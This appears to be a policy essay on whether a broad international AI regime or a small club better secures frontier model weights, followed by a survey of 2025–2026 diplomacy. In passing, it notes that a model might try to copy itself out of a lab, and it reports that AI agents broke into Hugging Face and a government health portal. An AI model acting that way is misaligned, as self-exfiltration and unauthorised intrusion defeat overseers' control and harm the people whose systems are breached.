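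AI also differs from these technologies because a model's weights can be copied. Intelsat could give its members free access to its inventions and technical data because a country with the drawings still needed a rocket, and the United States controlled the rockets. Inspectors who watched a furnace burn mustard gas knew that less of it remained, but watching someone delete a model's weights proves very little if there might be a copy elsewhere. Oppenheimer's colleagues counted on a year's warning after a government seized a plant, but a government that seized a data centre holding unencrypted weights could be running the model the same day.

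A regime can control a scarce physical input instead of relying on secrecy, and advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan assumed that uranium was rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found far more of it, and Summerscales notes that owning the mines was no longer a workable means of control. The plan also relied on fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb, which proved technically impossible. If the Soviet Union had signed in 1946, the plan's international Authority would have had to rebuild its system of control within about ten years. An AI regime that relies on scarce chips would need rules for changing its methods before chips stop being scarce.

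## Would wide membership make AI less secure?

People who propose restrictive clubs seldom spell out the security objection to an inclusive regime, but it is easy to reconstruct. It has four premises:

- More member states mean more people with access to frontier AI.
- More people with access mean more leaks.
- Nobody can recall a leaked model.
- A leak could be catastrophic.

If all four are true, a regime of 190 states is more dangerous than a club of five.

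The claim about recall is the best supported. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Anyone with a model's weights needs only chips and its basic design to run it. RAND estimated that this costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief can also ignore any restrictions the developer placed on its own service.

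Whether a leak would be catastrophic depends on what the model can do, who gets it, and how many chips they have. A criminal gang might use a stolen model to write malware, but only a thief with a great many chips could use one to automate AI research. A stolen model also goes out of date as its developer trains newer ones. Still, anyone who wants a restrictive club probably expects models so dangerous that one copy in the wrong hands would be a disaster. If we grant them that, as is fair, whether wide membership makes AI less secure depends on who would have access to the models.

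### How leaks add up

Suppose that n parties each hold a copy of the weights, and each has a chance p of leaking it in a given year. One party keeps its copy safe with probability 1 − p. If the parties' risks are independent, the chance that all of them keep their copies safe is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one leak is

$$P(\text{leak}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose each party has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a secret in any year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 10 per cent with five parties and about 64 per cent with fifty. Over five years, the chance with five parties rises to about 40 per cent, so even a small club couldn't count on keeping a secret for long.

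The n in the formula is the number of parties that hold the weights. If fifty states join a regime but only five parties hold the weights, the figure is 10 per cent again.

The formula also treats every party as equally risky. If four parties each have a 2 per cent risk and a fifth has a 30 per cent risk, the total is about 35 per cent, while fifty careful parties with a risk of 0.1 per cent each would have a total of only about 5 per cent. An attacker who can choose a target will look for the weakest party, so one careless member can add more risk than many careful ones.

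The assumption of independence is just as doubtful. If all fifty parties use the same chips and the only danger is a hidden flaw in those chips, they are all safe or all exposed together, and the chance of at least one leak stays at 2 per cent. If no two parties ever leaked in the same year, it would be 100 per cent. So when each of fifty parties has a 2 per cent risk, the total could be anywhere between 2 and 100 per cent. The 64 per cent figure comes from assuming independence.

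These points don't justify a regime that hands out copies of AI models freely. Other things being equal, each additional copy in another country increases the risk of losing control of the model. The question is therefore whether a regime can have many members but few copies.

### Using a model without holding it

A member state rarely needs the weights, since its hospitals and schools can use a finished system remotely. RAND recommends that even a lab's own staff use models through a controlled interface, so that they can work with a model but can't copy it. RAND considers this practical because most uses of a model don't require reading out the full weights.

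Frontier models are harder to steal because they are so large. Suppose that a model takes up two terabytes and its hardware lets out at most ten gigabytes a day. A thief would need 200 days to extract a full copy, but the limit would still allow about 1.5 billion words of answers every day. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and barely noticeable to legitimate users, while others thought that they would not work and would severely harm those users.

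Remote use has its own risks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists a model's outputs among the things a lab must protect, because a rival can use them to train another model to imitate the first ("distillation"). A member could also use the system for cyberattacks. But the operator can record and limit a member's requests and cut the member off, which it cannot do to a state with its own copy.

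### Splitting the key

Encryption can give many parties control over the weights without giving any of them a usable copy. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split an encryption key among several parties. In the simplest version, the key is a number marked on the vertical axis of a graph, and each party gets its own point elsewhere on a random line through it. A single point reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Any two parties can combine their points, draw the line and read off the key. More complicated curves allow higher thresholds, such as the six of nine founders that MacAskill's club would require.

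Splitting the key greatly reduces the risk of a leak. If nine parties each held a full copy and each had a 2 per cent risk of losing it each year, the chance of a leak would be about 17 per cent a year. If each held only a share of the key and a thief needed six shares, the chance of losing six in one year would be about five in a billion. That figure depends heavily on the thefts being independent, and one spying campaign could target all nine parties. Even so, adding members no longer adds risk in the same way. With fifty shareholders and a threshold of 34, for example, a thief would have to steal 34 shares.

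The protection applies only while the weights are in storage. To run a model, somebody has to assemble the key and decrypt the weights, which puts the complete model on the machines running it. Whoever controls the building might then be able to take it. Thiergart and colleagues want the weights to stay encrypted until they are inside the chip that uses them, but current chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on a separate processor, and the security claims for commercial chips don't cover physical attacks.

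### Where the weights live, and who guards them

The number of sites may therefore matter more than the number of members. Thiergart and colleagues propose that each group of machines with direct access to the weights be housed in a single facility, and that large amounts of data move between facilities only on encrypted physical media. They admit that this might rule out training one model across distant sites.

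MacAskill's club would spread its data centres across the founding countries, with half of them in the United States. It could easily have more sites to guard than a laboratory that had 190 member states but only three buildings.

Every site also has a host government. RAND warns that an organisation's weights will be much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have used state power against targets on their own soil. An inclusive regime would therefore have reason to be selective about which countries host sites, and some members would resent that.

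Security also depends on how many people can access a model's weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. An assembly of 190 states could adopt the stricter view, and most members would then have no citizen with access.

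Vetting the few people who work with the model weights is harder for an inclusive regime than for a club of allies. Thiergart and colleagues describe five tiers of checks, from routine screening to verified interviews, and still doubt that a private lab can vet its staff well enough without a government's help. Allies such as the Five Eyes already share secrets, but a laboratory staffed by rival powers would have to persuade them to accept one another's background checks or create its own system. Each power might also suspect the others of recommending spies. This is a real advantage for a club, though an inclusive regime could reduce it by recruiting widely for most jobs and narrowly for the few that involve the weights.

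A licensing agency largely avoids the problem, because the weights stay with the developers.

### What today's security can keep out

RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | An example of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
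| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Access only through an interface that resists copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and eight independent layers of defence |

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Thiergart and colleagues belong to a non-profit task force that wants frontier labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach that level within six months of deciding to. Their standard, still a preliminary draft, describes the attacker that SL5 should defend against as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to a billion dollars.

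Outsiders can't tell exactly how secure AI companies are now. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum post, put most labs at SL2 or SL3 and estimated that SL5 could take five years of research. Experts also disagree about how much security would be enough. RAND heard opinions ranging from SL3 measures being able to stop everybody to no system being able to seriously hinder the most capable states.

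On the evidence so far, the most capable states may be able to steal a model whether or not they belong to the organisation that built it. If so, membership would add little to what China could steal from an American club, or the United States from a Chinese one. Membership could matter more for states that are too weak to break in from outside but could place an employee inside. For those states, restricting access to the weights is more important than denying them a seat in the assembly.

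Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models as a kind of insider threat, since a model might try to copy itself out of the lab. That danger would be the same whether the regime had five members or 190.

### Fuchs and Khan

The atomic bomb project was about as closed as a large research programme can be. The United States ran it with British and Canadian partners and kept it secret from the Soviet Union, then an ally. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British mission. In 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. He confessed in January 1950.

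The Soviet Union was excluded from the Manhattan Project but still obtained secrets from it through spies. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, joined the project through Britain, a partner country. British security officials had reports of his Communist past but cleared him, and the Americans relied on their judgement. A critic of wide membership could reasonably argue that one extra partner was enough to cause a leak. But Theodore Hall, an American physicist, also passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and his access did not depend on a foreign partner.

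The case of Abdul Qadeer Khan seems to support the objection better. In 1972 Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, West German and Dutch consortium that developed centrifuges for enriching uranium. He helped translate German technical documents into Dutch for the partners. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with knowledge of centrifuge designs and of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan based its enrichment programme on that knowledge, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

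Working across borders did create an opening here, because a purely Dutch project would not have needed a translator for German plans. But Urenco had only three member countries, and Pakistan wasn't one of them. The leak came through a subcontractor's employee who saw far more than his job required. In the leak formula, he counts toward n even though no treaty mentioned him.

Both leaks came from small groups, so neither shows how well a regime with 190 members and strict access controls would keep secrets. People also remember these cases because the secrets got out, and are less likely to remember a programme that kept its secrets.

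The cases do show how much worse a leak of weights could be. Pakistan spent years turning Khan's knowledge into working centrifuges and did not test a bomb until 1998, whereas whoever stole an AI model would face no such delay.

### Which safety work rivals can share

Members of a regime that kept them away from model weights would still work together on safety, and that work could reveal useful knowledge. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four dangers of joint research: it might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give a partner a chance for sabotage. Some safety methods do make models more useful. Training on human feedback, for instance, improved both their behaviour and their performance.

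Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of work and rate research on verification and shared protocols as easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure or evaluations.

Verification rarely reveals how to build better AI, because it mostly checks existing claims. The main danger is that an inspector in a data centre might learn about the hardware and its weaknesses, or that one side might plant a flaw in the checking system that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the verification tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

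Shared protocols mostly contain what all sides already know. They could include standards for protecting model weights, so rival states might improve one another's security without revealing how their own systems work. Better security in China would also benefit the United States if it kept a dangerous model away from criminals.

Evaluations are riskier because testers have to find ways to get a model's best performance. The prompt "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and developers later built that approach into some reasoning models. A test for dangerous abilities also lets someone who wants those abilities measure their progress. Shared infrastructure can be misused too, since a computing cluster that runs safety experiments can also train an AI weapon.

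These ratings count in favour of a licensing agency, because most of its work is verification and common protocols. A shared frontier lab would need joint infrastructure and evaluations, where cooperation between rivals is harder. But Bucknall and colleagues do not tell states to avoid those areas. For instance, rivals could share the software for running tests without sharing the most sensitive tests.

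Rival states shared safety technology during the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which block unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that this kind of sharing signals a wish to avoid a race, and that if one state worked out how to control advanced AI and shared the method, others would probably adopt it. But as technologies become more complicated, explaining a safety device may require explaining the weapon it protects. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies took robust cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive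 information.

### What exclusion does to the risk

The calculation so far includes only leaks from people with access. Excluded states can also try to break in, and their reasons for trying depend partly on how the club treats them.

MacAskill recognises this, and the benefits he offers non-members are partly meant to discourage them from stealing weights, spying or racing. He also lists ways other countries could put pressure on the United States if it built AGI alone, including cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, war and threats to sell their own model weights to China. He presents these threats as reasons for the United States to join his club, but states left outside the club could make some of them too.

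The formula can also include theft by outsiders. Suppose that a club gives five parties access, each with the usual 2 per cent risk, and that two determined outsiders each have a 10 per cent chance a year of stealing the model. The total risk is about 27 per cent. Suppose instead that an inclusive regime admits both outsiders, letting them use the finished systems and vote on the rules. If they then put less effort into spying and their chance of success falls to 5 per cent each, the total risk with five parties holding the weights is about 18 per cent. The regime could give ten parties access and its risk would still be slightly lower than the club's.

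The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumed drop from 10 to 5 per cent. Allies spy on one another, and a state that has joined might spy more successfully because its citizens can visit the building. Anyone who claims that inclusion improves security therefore has to explain why states would steal less after joining. The case for a smaller club also has to include the risk of theft by the states it excludes.

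Exclusion may also encourage a race, which brings dangers that security measures cannot prevent. Using a formal model, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. A club that planned to turn a short lead into a permanent one would signal to outsiders that the race was decisive. In another model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using the technology if it is weak or its rivals are only moderately hostile. If its rivals are very hostile, it may take the risk of using the technology before learning to make it safe.

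### Knowledge in return for restraint

A leader could instead give a rival a reason not to race by sharing some of its discoveries. Stafford and Trager model this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, where the "laggard" gives up pursuing the most powerful technology in return.

In each period, either of two players may spend resources on research. Research sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both players. Each discovery also has a small chance of being the breakthrough to transformative AI, which brings the winner a lasting benefit and the loser lasting harm. Other discoveries are worth more to a player when only that player knows them. For example, if a discovery produces a benefit of 0.9 per period, the player who made it gets all of it while it is secret and 0.45 once both players know it.

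In the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, the deal ends and they race. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without doing research, and the leader is sure of winning. Both suffer fewer accidents, partly because the laggard receives only technology the leader has already tested.

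When the prize is large, whether the bargain holds can depend on how far ahead the leader is. In one worked example, both players keep the bargain if the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard thinks it might win and prefers to race. With a gap of three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to keep sharing. If losing would do much less harm, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader won't offer one because a race no longer threatens it much. Higher stakes can therefore make a bargain easier to reach.

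Paying the laggard not to race often fails where sharing knowledge with it would work. The gap widens while the payments continue, until the laggard is so far behind that the leader can stop paying without fear of a renewed race. The laggard expects this, so it races at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal.

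This is awkward for an inclusive regime that relies on remote access. Stafford and Trager mention access to a system through an interface as another kind of compensation, one that doesn't teach the laggard how the technology works. If such access works like a payment, the most secure way to include a state is also one of the easiest to withdraw later. A hospital that depends on a foreign data centre has little leverage if somebody switches off the service. Members could ask for other guarantees, such as shares of a key that the data centre needs to run, but then a few hostile members together might be able to shut it down.

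The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager tried one version in which the laggard could do research in secret and another in which the leader could hide discoveries. The bargain still held under some conditions, for example when the breakthrough was far away or accidents were very harmful. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no gap between leader and laggard makes cooperation possible, and both race. That is worrying for AI because even modest improvements are worth a lot of money.

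The model also has only two players, who cannot attack or sabotage each other, and it leaves out everyone else's welfare. The leader still gets transformative AI first, and the laggard is still harmed by losing. The model therefore gives more direct support to a club that shares knowledge with outsiders than to a regime in which outsiders have a vote.

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build a bomb, and nine have. Civilian help is not the only reason the rest have not, since many of them have allies with nuclear weapons. But some studies find that states receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue the bomb. One of those studies also finds that joining the treaty made a state less likely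 to start a weapons programme, which suggests that help should come with binding conditions.

### Hostile votes

Members with no access to the weights can still vote to weaken security. Suppose a shared lab requires two people to be present for any work on the weights, and some members propose dropping the requirement to save money. A few might be hoping to steal a model, while others might be short of money or owe somebody a favour.

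A regime could make its rules harder to loosen than to tighten. If tightening needed a simple majority and loosening needed three quarters of the votes, 48 states in an assembly of 190 could block any loosening. Hostile members could still vote with cautious ones for ever stricter rules, a danger much like the one Brundage sees in votes for delay.

Bucknall and colleagues see a similar risk in technical standards, which governments and companies often try to bend to their own advantage. Their example is Chinese actors who promoted international telecommunications standards that suited them and then enforced those standards on foreign companies in China. They add that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work.

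A harder problem is that members voting on security can't judge whether a lab is secure enough without learning its weaknesses, which a spy would want to know. A regime could give the details to a small inspection team and let the assembly vote on the team's conclusions. The assembly would then have to trust the team, and states with nobody on it would have less say than their votes suggest. A club that withheld the details from the outsiders it governed would face a stronger form of the same complaint.

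### Know-how that walks out of the door

The methods for training a good model are harder to contain than its weights, which are a large file that a lab can lock up. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that this know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that some of it can escape through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. They identify 44 ways an attacker might get it.

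The main proposed safeguard is to divide the work so that few people know a whole method. Against the most capable states, a lab might also need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These measures would make the lab an unpleasant place to work and partly defeat its purpose of bringing together scientists from many countries.

*Comment on "Learning to Build the Bomb"* (2008) discusses a similar argument about nuclear weapons, Alisa Carrigan's view that preventing proliferation requires controls on knowledge, including the tacit kind that people pick up by working in sensitive facilities. The comment objects that the same reasoning would justify controlling books and journals, and eventually destroying other countries' laboratories and libraries. That objection goes too far as a reply to someone who only wants to limit who works in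 a frontier AI lab, because a lab can keep a visiting scientist out of one room without anyone restricting publications or destroying libraries.

Staff turnover would make the problem worse. If a shared lab hired from forty countries on three-year contracts, hundreds of people might go home knowing how to train a frontier model. They would still need chips, so a regime with firm control over chips could tolerate some spread of this knowledge. It could tolerate less as better methods reduced the number of chips needed, and the departing staff would have learned some of those methods.

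A licensing agency spreads much less know-how because its members' citizens don't work in the developers' laboratories, though its inspectors might still carry some home. Someone choosing between the two inclusive designs on security alone would have good reason to prefer the agency.

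## Would the leading AI powers join, and what does refusal prove?

The United States and China train most of the world's frontier models, so a shared frontier lab or a licensing agency without either would leave much of the danger unaddressed. Events in 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence of whether they would join. States readily joined bodies that discuss AI, study it, or help poorer countries develop their own, but no state accepted binding limits on frontier AI from a body open to all states, and none of the new bodies asked for any.

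### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has two AI bodies that serve all its members. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who review the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss what to do. Neither body can make rules. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems* contains the speech in which Secretary-General António Guterres launched the Dialogue in 2025 and promised that every country could take part.

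The Dialogue did attract newcomers. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first meeting, in July 2026, had never taken part in a debate on AI before (Berliner Zeitung, *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*). More leaders also raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week, with 135 doing so in 2026, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

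The General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025 without a vote. A month later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China and many American allies voted in favour.

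The American vote is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a licensing agency, because it concerned a panel that only writes reports. The panel still started work without American support, and WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) mentions the brief the panel released in September on the risk of humans losing control of AI. But an agency that licenses frontier training, unlike a panel that studies AI, would need Washington's approval.

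### The China-led organisation

China proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. For a year no country formally announced that it would join. Then 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters.

Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counts ten African and twelve Asian signatories, and names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The fullest list is in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, from the car site Supercar Blondie, but its regional totals match those of Reuters. The list includes no member of the EU or the G7, and none of the nine states that MacAskill wants as founders of his club.

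By November WAICO had 38 founding members. Governments still have to approve the agreement at home, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the 38 to do so. It also says China intends WAICO to focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the agreement aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and the aims it describes don't limit what a member may train.

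Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other international AI bodies and agreements shortly before the signing. Most of them work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They scored each arrangement from zero to five by how much of an organisation's usual apparatus it had, such as a budget and voting rules. WAICO scored one, and the EU's AI Act scored five. On their figures, the four arrangements open to every state average two points, compared with three and a half for the four that screen members for shared values and a little under two for the three classed simply as clubs, such as the BRICS statement on AI.

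Guey and colleagues also scored each body's priorities by adding up its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the EU's AI Act −2, and the UN panel and Dialogue 0. WAICO would admit any sovereign state without testing its values, so in membership it is as open as an inclusive regime could be. But Guey and colleagues found that nobody had yet settled who would pay for it or who would make its decisions.

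WAICO shows that dozens of states want a place in an AI organisation even if the United States stays away. But it doesn't require China to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, so WAICO is no evidence of whether China would agree to that.

### Two calls for something stronger

Governments came closest to jointly asking for a licensing agency in September 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), available on the Finnish president's website. The appeal asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to work towards an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (News, *Norway,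 Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

Twenty-two leaders endorsed the call, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the launch list did not include the United States, China, Britain or France, and that the call is non-binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. The leaders of South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan endorsed it two months after their countries signed up to WAICO, so at least three governments saw no need to choose between the two.

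On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, warning it about their own products. Such a warning from company heads is unusual, but the briefing committed nobody to anything. The Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member state, and the United States and China can each veto such obligations.

Guterres made the other call on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him calling for a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework", which he wants within a year and with independent oversight. According to Berliner Zeitung, he wants national approaches that fit together rather than one global model. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing,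 and the summit's final declaration is a political appeal. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to get governments to meet his deadline.

The Bridgetown participants agreed most easily on capacity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that they proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. Guterres has also proposed a fund for building capacity, with initial pledges of about three billion dollars, but the declaration names no donors.

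One suggestion at the summit included a means of enforcement. In a video message, President Macron of France said companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the appeal. Macron's condition resembles the trade penalty in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, but it would apply to companies, including those of countries that stayed out.

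### What Washington and Beijing agreed with each other

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have found it easier to deal with each other than with a universal body. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House planned for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November. Beijing kept the older term, though Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes its foreign ministry as saying it respects the American wording.

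The two sides number the meetings differently. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired a first round in September and that both sides have confirmed the next one for 27 November. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that the US administration considers the November talks the first. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

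Bessent expects the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, calls for a more demanding agenda, in which the two governments would agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report. A penalty for not reporting would go further than anything in the UN's bodies or WAICO, though it would cover only two countries.

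Experts who spoke to Voice of America expected less. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report incidents. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. He says China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up.

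Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days before the meeting the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres.

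| Arrangement | United States | China | What participants agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Voted against the panel's members | Voted for them | Hear evidence and talk |
| WAICO | Outside | Founder and host | Cooperate and build capacity |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Not on the list at launch | Not on the list at launch | Work towards a UN institution for standards and verification |
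| US–China dialogue | Takes part | Takes part | Talk, and warn each other of serious incidents |
| Shenzhen understanding | Agreed | Agreed | Keep humans involved in major military decisions |
| Bridgetown appeal | No known commitment | No known commitment | Nothing that binds them |

China appears more willing in this table, and its officials say they want the UN at the centre of AI governance. When a reporter asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, a foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to closed and exclusive "small circles" (曾 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, a Chinese news agency report). But Beijing risks very little by praising a UN-led regime while everyone expects Washington to block one. We'd learn more if the United States accepted inspections and China then had to respond.

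### How far positions moved in 2026

By November, Trump's remarks suggested that the American vote in February did not reflect a settled policy of refusing all cooperation on AI. After meeting Xi, he said they both thought that having at least minimal safeguards was positive. He admitted that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

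*‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports, however, that on the same day as the Shenzhen meeting Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are consistent. Washington has become more willing to make arrangements with the one country it regards as a serious competitor, but its position on a universal body with authority over American companies has not visibly changed since Kratsios spoke in September 2025.

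On one year's evidence, a confident forecast that the United States and China would agree on nothing about AI would have been wrong, while a confident forecast that the United States would refuse a universal regulator would have been right. But the second forecast covers one government over a short time, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the chance of Washington agreeing to an inclusive regime were only 4 per cent in any year, and the years were independent, the chance of it agreeing within ten years would be about one in three. That ten-year figure matters little to someone who expects the decisive AI systems before 2029, but someone who expects them in the 2040s should hesitate to say that Washington will never join.

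Independence is a poor assumption here anyway, because shocks seem to matter. The talks followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and VOA reports that Australia later said one of the agents had breached a government health data portal. Another incident could speed up an agreement or slow it down. Bessent blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks and concludes that the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier. Forecasting what governments will accept in 2028 also requires forecasting such incidents, which nobody has shown much skill at doing.

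Head Topics' report on the Bridgetown summit, *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, describes international regulation of AI as "little more than a pipe dream", because both superpowers are seeking the upper hand. That is probably right as a prediction for the next year or two. People often conclude from it that such regulation is infeasible, but that conclusion needs a further argument.

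### Dancing like a chicken

The philosopher David Estlund uses an example to distinguish what people won't do from what they can't do. Almost anyone could dance like a chicken in front of their boss. We can confidently predict that almost nobody ever will, but it would be absurd to conclude that people are unable to.

For Estlund, a person is able to do something when they would tend to succeed if they tried and did not give up, however unlikely they are to try. He cares about this because people use predictions about themselves as excuses. A man who dumps his rubbish by the side of the road can't defend himself by saying he is too selfish to take it to the tip. He would succeed if he tried, and we are complaining about his unwillingness.

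Lawford-Smith's formula for degrees of feasibility works similarly, since it asks how likely an outcome is given the best action available and leaves out the agent's own reluctance. If we assume that no government joins a regime without trying to, the two ideas fit together in one line:

$$P(\text{joins}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the American government will seriously try to join an inclusive regime in the next few years, and a 60 per cent chance that it would succeed if it tried. The chance that it joins is then 3 per cent, so a journalist who reports that membership is very unlikely is right. But on these figures the United States is probably able to join, because it would probably succeed if it tried.

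Both numbers are invented, and someone could dispute the second. But none of the refusals in 2025 and 2026 came after a failed attempt. Washington voted no or said it opposed the idea, without first trying to set up a licensing system under UN standards. Nobody had offered it a full treaty, either. "Globalist regulation" is a label for something Trump dislikes, and we learn less from a refusal of that label than from a refusal of particular terms, such as the Soviet refusal of a detailed plan in 1946.

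Some versions of an inclusive regime might fail Estlund's test. For example, if a licensing agency depended on inspection methods that nobody had yet developed, the powers could try hard to set it up and still fail.

### What would it take to change their minds?

Estlund's test can seem too easy to pass. Someone with a severe fear of public embarrassment would succeed at the chicken dance if she tried, but perhaps nothing could get her to try. The political theorist Zofia Stemplowska asks instead whether some incentive would get the person to do it. Most employees would do the dance for a million dollars. If no incentive would move a person, we have some reason to say that the act isn't feasible for them.

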